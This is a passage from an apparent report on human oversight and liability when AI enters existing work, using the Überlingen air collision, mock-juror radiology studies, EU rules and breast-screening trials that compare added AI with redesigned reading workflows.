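| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
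| 29 | The controller repeated the order to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported that they were following TCAS, but the controller did not hear |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

A co-pilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS and descended too.

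The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same one. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level.

Both crews could find support for what they did. The Boeing's operator based its training on US guidance to respond to an advisory immediately. The Tupolev's flight manual listed keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flight rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". But ICAO (2002) pointed out that, since 1997, its training objectives had included following the advisory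 if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal published the opposite reading, that ICAO's main rules gave the controller precedence.

Airlines had added TCAS to existing cockpits, where it shared a small dial with the vertical speed, and ICAO had added it to existing procedures. ICAO's rules required controllers to treat aircraft with the system exactly like aircraft without it. Controllers also had no automatic way to see that a crew had received an advisory, so the Zurich controller did not know that his order contradicted one.

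### Who had to act, and who kept the equipment working

The Zurich controller was working alone at two desks, each with its own screen and radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. In the minutes before the collision, the controller was mostly occupied with a delayed Airbus approaching a nearby airport.

Technicians were also upgrading the radar system that night. Their work removed the visual warning of aircraft on conflicting paths, but the controller did not know this because nothing on his screen showed it. They had also switched off the main telephone lines. Three other colleagues were in the control room to support him or the technicians, but he did not know their tasks.

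A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. He did not contact the aircraft directly because the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich first. The controller in Zurich had the authority to act but did not know about the danger. Zurich's manual required someone to tell neighbouring centres when the phones were off, but it did not assign that job to anyone.

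| Question | At Überlingen | When AI flags scans in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | One controller covering two desks | Who reads a flagged scan, and how soon? |
| Whose judgement prevails? | The manuals disagreed | Can a radiologist dismiss a flag alone? |
| Who maintains the system? | Technicians disabled a warning without the controller's knowledge | Who tells radiologists that the AI is down or has changed? |
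| Who is liable? | Courts were still deciding years later | The radiologist, the hospital or the maker? |

### How the rules and equipment changed

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier, in January 2001, when two airliners carrying 677 people almost collided over Japan. One crew had followed a controller's order to descend instead of an advisory to climb. The pilots avoided the collision with late, violent manoeuvres that injured about 100 people. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the Japanese investigators' report, published eleven days after Überlingen, led ICAO to review its rules.

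The new procedures took effect in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004). Pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO also gave warnings for stalls, wind shear and nearby ground precedence over TCAS. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also covers controllers, who must not try to change an aircraft's path from the time its crew reports an advisory until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

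Giving TCAS priority made sense because pilots have only seconds to act, the two aircraft's units coordinate with each other, and, as the BFU argued, a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides. These reasons seldom apply to a radiologist, who usually has time to look again and may have information about the patient that the AI lacks. A hospital can therefore give the radiologist the final say and, as aviation did, set that rule before the next disagreement.

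Engineers also changed the equipment. The version of TCAS at Überlingen could reverse its instructions, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft stayed at nearly the same height as they descended, so it never did. Version 7.1 detects this situation and can tell the crew following its instructions to reverse direction. A European Commission rule (2025) requires this version, or a newer system called ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers. In European simulations, ACAS Xa produced about 60% fewer advisories than version 7.1. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) examined another option, letting the autopilot carry out the advisory.

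Pilots have not always complied, even with a clear rule. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, reports that in a year of European radar data, pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. The 38% figure needs some care, because *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* explains that the stricter of two scoring methods counted a correct but weak response as a failure, though this does not explain the opposite manoeuvres. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) add that some aircraft fly through European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings, so it still matters who maintains the system.

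### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, though they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

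The Zurich controller partly fits this description. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* recounts that the press blamed him and that a victim's father later killed him. He did make a mistake. The conflict was visible on his radar, and a simple instruction a few minutes earlier would have resolved it. But his employer had left him without a colleague, a working phone line or the usual warning.

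Public blame fell on the nearest person, but the courts mostly held parties outside the control room legally responsible. In 2006 a German court ruled that Germany was liable to the Russian airline because the country had never validly transferred control of that airspace to the Swiss air traffic company. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

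The idea is harder to apply when the operator had real control. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an otherwise working aircraft. The sensors recovered within about a minute, and the pilots had more than four minutes and repeated stall warnings before impact. They clearly had physical control. Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, so the airline and the designers share responsibility for how the pilots used that control. This is a fair explanation of the pilots' mistakes, but it does not show that they had no control.

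A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a closer test because it involved AI. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. US investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had recently cut the crew from two to one, supervised its operators poorly, and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

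She could have prevented the crash and neglected a basic duty, so it would be wrong to treat her only as a scapegoat. But Uber had also given her a task that people are known to do badly, then removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse. Elish's idea works best as a prompt to check what the operator knew, how much time they had, what they could have done, and who else had made the task harder, rather than as proof that the operator was blameless.

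### How mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that adding AI can change how people judge a doctor even when the doctor's mistake is the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Each participant read one of five versions. One version had no AI, and in the other four the AI had either missed the problem too or found it, with participants either told or not told how often it was wrong.

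Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, warned that missing something the AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving participants the AI's error rates made them judge less harshly.

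Error rates matter in a lawsuit because the jury sees only one case, in which the AI was right and a patient was harmed. In the screening example earlier, six out of seven alerts were false, so a radiologist who dismissed a typical alert would usually be right. Nobody sues over those correct dismissals, so the one that reaches a jury looks more careless than it was.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment on the order of reading, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. In the story, the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, 2026). In both versions, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist disagreed.

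Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* compares how participants judged a radiologist in two versions of a case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The figure was 53% when the radiologist first read the scan without the AI and then read it again after the AI had flagged it.

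This is a large difference for a change in workflow that did not help the patient. It may reflect the independent first opinion or the extra effort of reading twice. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. A version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would help to separate them. Two readings also take longer, so a hospital that adopts this order for legal protection needs to provide the time. If radiologists only glance at the scan the first time to have a reading on record, that may impress a jury without making the diagnosis safer.

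*Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors judged a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose. Even when the dose was wrong and harmed the patient, they viewed the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, particularly when it recommended standard care. If doctors expect this reaction, they have a reason to follow AI advice they doubt. Together with the radiology results, this suggests that fear of being sued could increase automation bias.

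Participants in these experiments judged short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and many claims settle before a trial. The experiments are better evidence about the direction of people's reactions than about how often a radiologist would lose in court.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out unusually detailed duties of human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, as well as AI in many medical devices. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject a result and stop the system.

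The law calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer. Deployers have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs;
- suspend use and tell the maker if the system may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

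The Act addresses the first two of the four questions fairly well, because it requires deployers to name overseers and give them authority to disagree. But it sets no limit on how many results one person may review in an hour. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but regulators and courts will have to decide whether it does. If it does not, an employer might satisfy the wording with a trained reviewer who has thirty seconds per case.

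Other laws govern compensation for injured people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for harm from a defective product even if the injured person cannot prove negligence. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules will still apply to disputes over older systems.

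In the United States, malpractice is mainly a matter of state law. A patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in that field, and caused an injury as a result. A doctor who uses AI still has that duty, so "the software recommended it" is not a complete defence. Disagreeing with the AI is not automatically negligent either. Expert witnesses help the court decide what a competent doctor would have done, and their answer may change as AI becomes a normal part of practice.

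Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of doctors they employ, and may be liable themselves for choosing or maintaining equipment badly. A patient can also sue the maker, but US product liability law has often been hard to apply to software. Makers of drugs and medical devices can often argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who then had to use professional judgement. Courts have not settled how far that argument extends to AI.

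### Does a human sign-off protect patients?

Many organisations respond to these uncertainties by requiring a person to approve everything the AI produces. This can protect patients. The reviewers described earlier missed many of the AI's errors but caught some, and a person may know something the software was never given. A named reviewer also has a personal reason to check carefully, and the patient can question them.

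Critics reply that the signature mainly protects the vendor. They have a point, particularly in the United States. Some clinical decision support software there is not regulated as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The vendor benefits from the assumption that a doctor will check each recommendation, but the hospital decides whether the doctor has time to do so. If a patient is harmed, the vendor can point to the doctor's approval as evidence that the doctor made the final decision.

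A signature offers only partial protection, however. It does not remove a maker's liability for a defective product, and the new EU rules will make some claims against makers easier. It also does little to protect an American hospital from a patient's claim, since the hospital is usually legally responsible for its employees' actions. But the hospital still benefits because it can pay for a quick approval and describe it as human oversight.

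Faas and colleagues distinguish approving an output as a required step from being able to correct the system from outside it. They argue that a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight and may end up responsible for results they could not influence. Wu and colleagues add that accountability is incomplete if the responsible person lacks the information to reconstruct how a decision was made. Both groups make arguments about what oversight requires, but neither measured whether patients do better when those requirements are met.

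They do suggest a practical way to tell whether a sign-off is likely to help, which is to check whether the reviewer has enough time for a careful review. Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist to approve 240 AI-read scans in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. If a careful reading takes six minutes, the radiologist has time for only 80. The other 160 signatures let the hospital and the vendor blame the radiologist but do little to protect those patients. The hospital could hire two more radiologists or send fewer scans through the AI. Where the law allows, it could also record openly that the AI read some scans alone, so that a patient harmed by one of them would know whose decision to challenge.

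## Does redesigning the workflow work better than adding the tool?

In breast screening, where researchers have measured both, redesigning the workflow has generally worked better than adding a tool. The redesigned workflows mostly found at least as many cancers as before, with roughly 20% to 45% less reading. Adding modern AI to the old workflow finds more cancers, but staff have to look at more images and call back more healthy women. None of the studies described here randomly assigned women to either the old workflow with AI added or a redesigned workflow using the same AI, so this conclusion depends on combining several kinds of evidence.

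Breast screening is easier to study than most work because every examination ends in a yes-or-no decision, programmes make hundreds of thousands of these decisions, and later diagnoses show which were wrong.

### How screening programmes read mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer one at regular intervals to women without symptoms. A reader, usually a radiologist, examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

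In single reading, the usual practice in the United States, one person makes this decision. Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two people examine each woman's images. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some centres also use arbitration when both readers want a recall. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that double reading with arbitration improves accuracy and keeps recalls low, but takes a lot of time when radiologists are scarce. Much of that time goes on normal images. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

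An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers grew quickly after the mammogram, and mammogram readers missed others. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers. The number of interval cancers is a stricter test of a screening programme than the number of cancers it finds, because a programme can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. It can reduce interval cancers only by finding those that would soon have caused symptoms.

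### Adding older detection software

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software after it showed promising results on selected sets of mammograms. The software marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether each mark meant anything. Clinics could install it without changing who read the images or how they reached a decision.

Seven of 43 facilities in three American states began using the software between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their radiologists recalled 13.2% of women instead of 10.1%, or about 31 more per 1,000 mammograms. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, or about three per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before, which was not a clear gain. Sensitivity appeared to rise from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the later period had cancer,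 so the increase could be due to chance.

The software spread anyway, probably helped by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, which began paying more for mammograms read with it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

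The study also included 107 radiologists who sometimes read with the software and sometimes without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have looked less carefully where the software had made no mark, which would be automation bias. But Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this smaller comparison, and clinics may have used the software more often for difficult cases.

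At best, the software would help a radiologist find one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. It would be understandable for radiologists to ignore nearly all the marks, and this might explain why recalls rose in the earlier period but were no higher with the software in the later study.

English researchers used the same type of software in place of a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports their trial with 31,057 women at three centres. For most of the women, two readers checked the mammograms without the software and one reader checked them with it. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and the single reader with the software found 198. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the two readers, or about five more in every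 1,000.

Software therefore seemed able to replace a second reader in England, even though it had brought no measurable benefit to a lone reader in America. The English trial had no group with one reader and no software, so part of the result may be that one careful reader does nearly as well as two.

### Letting AI decide how many people read

The Swedish trial MASAI tested a redesigned workflow with modern AI on almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how staff read it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, set out the rules:

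- For scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram without seeing any marks from the AI.
- For scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read it with the AI's marks visible.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks visible.

Radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, that works out to about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The researchers reported a 44% reduction in a 2023 interim analysis.

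Removing readers almost automatically produces a cut like this, so the important question is whether the programme missed more cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the other group (93 cases).

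The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate in the AI group was at most 20% higher than in the other group. It was 0.88 times the other group's rate, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the AI workflow passed. But the range also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer nevertheless announced a 12% reduction, which an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes as nonsignificant.

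Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group (338 versus 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening might have found many of them when they were larger, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and later screening rounds should help to show how many.

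Even with that uncertainty, a programme is much better off if its radiologists do 44% less reading without a detectable loss of safety, particularly if it is short of radiologists. The trial covered one country, one type of X-ray machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It changed both the number of readers and the marks they saw, and had no group in which AI was added to ordinary reading by two radiologists. It therefore shows that this redesign worked, but not that it worked better than adding the same AI would have.

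Results from routine screening in Denmark were similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while the amount of reading fell by 33.5% and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings. These results did not come from a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

### One AI in 17 workflows

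The Scottish GEMINI study comes closer to separating the effect of the workflow from that of the software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed one commercial AI in 17 workflows, using data from the same 10,889 women screened by the health service in and around Aberdeen in 2023.

Staff read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's results for the same images. If the AI flagged a woman for recall and the staff had decided against it, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks on the screen. The AI affected patients only through this extra read. The researchers had separate records of each reader's decisions and the AI's results, so they could calculate how other workflows would have handled the same women.

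The extra read found 11 cancers on top of the 106 that staff had found, an increase of 10.4%. To find them, the senior readers reviewed 1,345 women's images and recalled 55 women. Recalls rose by 11.3% and human readings by 6%. The 6% is based on one reader per review, but two or three took part in each, so the increase would be about 12% or 18%.

The main redesigned workflow kept this extra read but removed many of the second readings:

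1. One person and the AI each read the mammogram.
2. If neither favours a recall, the woman gets a normal result without a second human reading.
3. If either does, a second person reads the mammogram, and arbitration settles any disagreement.
4. If staff decide against a recall but the AI's score is above a higher threshold, senior readers look again.

The second step alone would have cut readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% while still finding all 106 cancers. Recalls fall because a second reader sometimes raises a false alarm about a woman whom the first reader and the AI would both have cleared. The fourth step adds back 6% of readings and 11.3% of recalls. Together, the two steps reduce readings by 31%, leave recalls almost unchanged, and find the 11 additional cancers.

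| Workflow | Cancers found, compared with 106 | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, plus an extra read when AI disagrees (live) | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% |
| The same, with a stricter AI threshold | 10 more | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both favour no recall | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
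| Main redesign, with fewer second readings and the live extra read | 11 more | −0.8% | −31% |

The same AI could therefore increase or reduce the work, depending on where in the workflow the service used it. But changing the workflow did not always improve it. Six of the ten workflows that combined an extra read with fewer second readings would have raised recalls, by 2.7% to 12.0%. The 31% saving also assumes that one person does each extra review. It falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three, so a service that kept the live study's staffing would save considerably less.

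The workflow found all 106 cancers with fewer second readings, which is encouraging, but 106 is a small sample. If the workflow actually missed 3% of the cancers that double reading finds, a sample of this size would still show no misses about one time in 25. Some of the researchers worked for the AI's maker, but health-service and university staff did the main analysis in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

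### When the AI did not receive the images

In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says there is "a rather low bar to get started" because a clinic mainly has to connect the AI to its existing computer systems. In Aberdeen, that connection failed for 4,992 women, 29% of those in the study. A coding error in older software ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the women's images never reached the AI.

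The women lost only the chance of an extra check, because two people still read every mammogram as usual. In the redesigned workflow, the service would have had to notice the failure and find a second reader for each woman, or some would have had one reading instead of the planned two. A redesign can remove a safeguard that staff later need, as happened when the hospital in Pittsburgh moved emergency drugs away from the bedside.

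The timeout would also have reduced the savings. Of the remaining women, about a tenth had images the AI could not read because they fell outside its intended use. Together, the two problems would have cut the saving from 31% to about 20% across everyone in the study. Fixing the timeout would raise it only to about 28%, because the women whose images the AI cannot read would still need two human readers.

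### Replacing one reader and keeping the panel

Some services may prefer to give the AI the second reader's job and change nothing else. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past mammograms from two London screening centres, knowing which women had developed cancer over the next 39 months. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would in a clinic. Some cases had been read by two humans, as is usual, and others by a human and a Google AI.

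The final decisions were about equally good. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. (Sensitivity looks low because the count includes cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time.)

The AI looked much more useful before arbitration. Either the first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of the women who went on to have interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Most of the possible early diagnoses were lost because the pairs decided not to recall the women.

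In all, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. It would be easy to blame them for distrusting a better reader, but the details are kinder to them. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The wrong place | 36 |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
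| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |

In the 36 cases, a pair that examined the marked area and saw nothing wrong made a reasonable decision. The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are the clearest missed opportunities. Even some of those cancers may have been too faint to justify a recall, since the original screening had missed 80 of the 93.

The pairs also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They stopped about 25 false alarms for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. Always following the AI would have found more cancers but recalled thousands of healthy women.

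The AI did little to help the pairs tell the two apart. It drew boxes on the images without giving the type of abnormality or a confidence value. It also did not use earlier mammograms, which existed for three-quarters of the 93 women. A reader who sees that a spot has not changed in three years has good reason to dismiss it, and the readers knew that the AI lacked this information. A human second reader can also look at the earlier images. Warren and colleagues suggest including earlier images in the AI's analysis, giving a confidence value for each box, and telling readers later which women had cancer.

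The arbitration panels would also have been busier. Replacing one reader with AI halved the ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The first centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, so it started from 891 cases, and the AI disagreed with the first reader much more often than a human second reader had. The second centre already arbitrated every recall and started from 2,558 cases. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a smaller saving of about a third at each centre.

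The saving is still worth having, but it may not go to the people who need it. In some services only senior staff arbitrate, so they could have more work while their colleagues have less. Sossavi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 13 studies covering about a million screenings, most of them simulations. Workflows that used AI to sort cases cut recalls by 11% and first readings by 44% to 70%, without finding fewer cancers. Replacing the second reader with AI also preserved detection, but the effect on recalls varied, and the change could simply move work to arbitration.

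### What simulations leave out

Another study of the same Google AI shows how a simulation can overestimate the benefit by leaving out arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would increase cancer detection by at least 17.7% at five British services, before allowing for arbitration. When Warren's readers arbitrated real cases at two centres, detection was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The different mix of services may explain part of the gap, but the 17.7% figure also counted every flagged cancer as detected, and the arbitration panels dismissed many of them.

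People may also respond differently to a colleague and to an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists received a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion if it came from the AI, but they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct findings. The study used images from only 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, so the radiologists expected cancer much more often than in ordinary screening. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes staff would treat an AI's opinion like a colleague's.

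GEMINI's simulated workflows have the same weakness. The first readers in Aberdeen knew that a colleague would read every mammogram after them. If their normal result became final whenever the AI agreed, they might take more care, recall more women to be safe, or relax because the AI was also checking. The second readers' work would change too, because they would see mostly suspicious images. The researchers acknowledge that their calculations assume none of this affects how well people read. They also do not yet have the three-year follow-up on interval cancers.

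A live service also has to set the AI's threshold for current patients and machines. Kelly's group ran the Google AI on new mammograms at two London services without letting it affect care. With a threshold chosen from older images, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the readers' 4.7%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause of the AI's higher recall rates. A service that had already removed its second readers would have sent two or three times the expected number of cases to arbitration during those two weeks.

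MASAI avoids most of these problems because its radiologists worked in the redesigned workflow. It therefore deserves more weight than any simulation, even though it tested only one design.

### Did the software or the workflow make the difference?

Comparing the older software's failure with MASAI's success makes redesign look better than the evidence justifies, because the software also improved greatly. An older program in British screening made 1.59 false marks per woman, while the Google AI made 0.12. Some of the early studies also used film, while the later ones used digital images.

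The programmes differed too. American radiologists mostly read alone and recalled about one woman in ten, while Swedish radiologists read in pairs and recalled about one in fifty. In a programme like Sweden's, a tool that marks extra suspicious areas is less likely to raise recalls, and a second radiologist can check its marks. The American studies also compared groups that were not randomly assigned, whereas MASAI was a randomised trial.

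Comparing all four combinations of older or modern software with an existing or redesigned workflow can roughly separate the effect of the software's age from that of the workflow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers one combination, in which a modern AI was added to double reading at six German sites.

| | Added to the existing readers | Used in place of some human reading |
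|---|---|---|
| Older software | United States: no clear gain in cancers found, and more recalls in the earlier period | England: one reader found 198 cancers and two found 199, with slightly more recalls |
| Modern AI | Germany and Aberdeen: about 10% more cancers, with more recalls and more reading | Sweden: 29% more cancers found at screening, with 44% less reading |

Modern AI found more cancers in both columns, which suggests that better software explains much of the gain. Only the right-hand column shows less reading, and even the older software allowed it there. A service that buys a better AI but changes nothing else can therefore expect to find more cancers, but not to need fewer readers. The comparison is rough because the four cells cover different countries and decades, and the English trial was the only one of its kind here with the older software.

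### When adding the AI is the better choice

Adding an AI makes sense if a service has enough staff and mainly wants to find more cancers. The German study analysed results for 15,356 women and treated the AI as a third reader. Cases it rated high-risk went to the usual consensus meeting (the German form of arbitration). Because the two human readers had not seen the AI's results, Lehnen and colleagues could also estimate the effect of replacing one of them with the AI.

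| Workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Cases at the consensus meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 105 | 689 | 1,403 |
| One reader and AI (estimated) | About 110 | 704 | 1,848 |
| Two readers and AI | 115 | 838 | 2,264 |

Keeping the second reader found about five more cancers than replacing that reader, but it required 15,356 more readings and led to 134 more recalls. At a minute per reading, the extra readings take roughly 50 hours for each additional cancer, not counting the meetings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the readers could do with the time and on which cancers they find. The AI missed 13 cancers that human readers caught, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows more slowly.

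The extra read in Aberdeen took much less staff time. Most reviews lasted less than 30 seconds, and the recorded times add up to no more than about 19 hours. Because three readers took part, that is about five hours of staff time for each additional cancer, not counting the tests for 44 recalled women who did not have cancer. A service that could spare a few hours a week might reasonably choose the extra read even if it never removed any second readings.

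Adding the tool to the existing workflow is also safer while a service does not know how the AI will behave on its own machines. The timeout in Aberdeen and the wrong threshold in London did little harm because the old workflow was still running. Sometimes a service cannot redesign the workflow. When Kelly's group studied the British programme, its rules required two human readers, its national software could not accept an AI's results automatically, and eight of the nine services they interviewed used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next. But the United Kingdom has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues, so it is a poor place to keep adding work for them.

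Double reading makes redesign unusually easy, because a programme can drop one of two readings and still have a person look at every image. An American clinic with a single reader could cut its reading by a similar amount only by letting the AI clear some women whose images no person checks. Sossavi and colleagues describe simulations of such workflows in which detection barely changed, but no human reader would be there to catch a cancer that the AI missed in this group. Most offices are closer to the American clinic, with one person doing each task. They may gain more from using AI to decide which cases need a second person than from using it to replace the only one.

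## How should AI be introduced into work that already runs?

An organisation should introduce AI in small steps that it can undo. It should study the existing work, run the AI on real cases without acting on the results, and decide who does what. Then it should start in one place and measure what happens. Nobody has compared this whole sequence with simply installing a tool, and the evidence for its parts varies. Much of it concerns hospital and cockpit equipment that did not use AI.

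| Practice, in order | Failure it helps to prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how people really do the work | The tool disrupts a step that nobody wrote down | Case studies |
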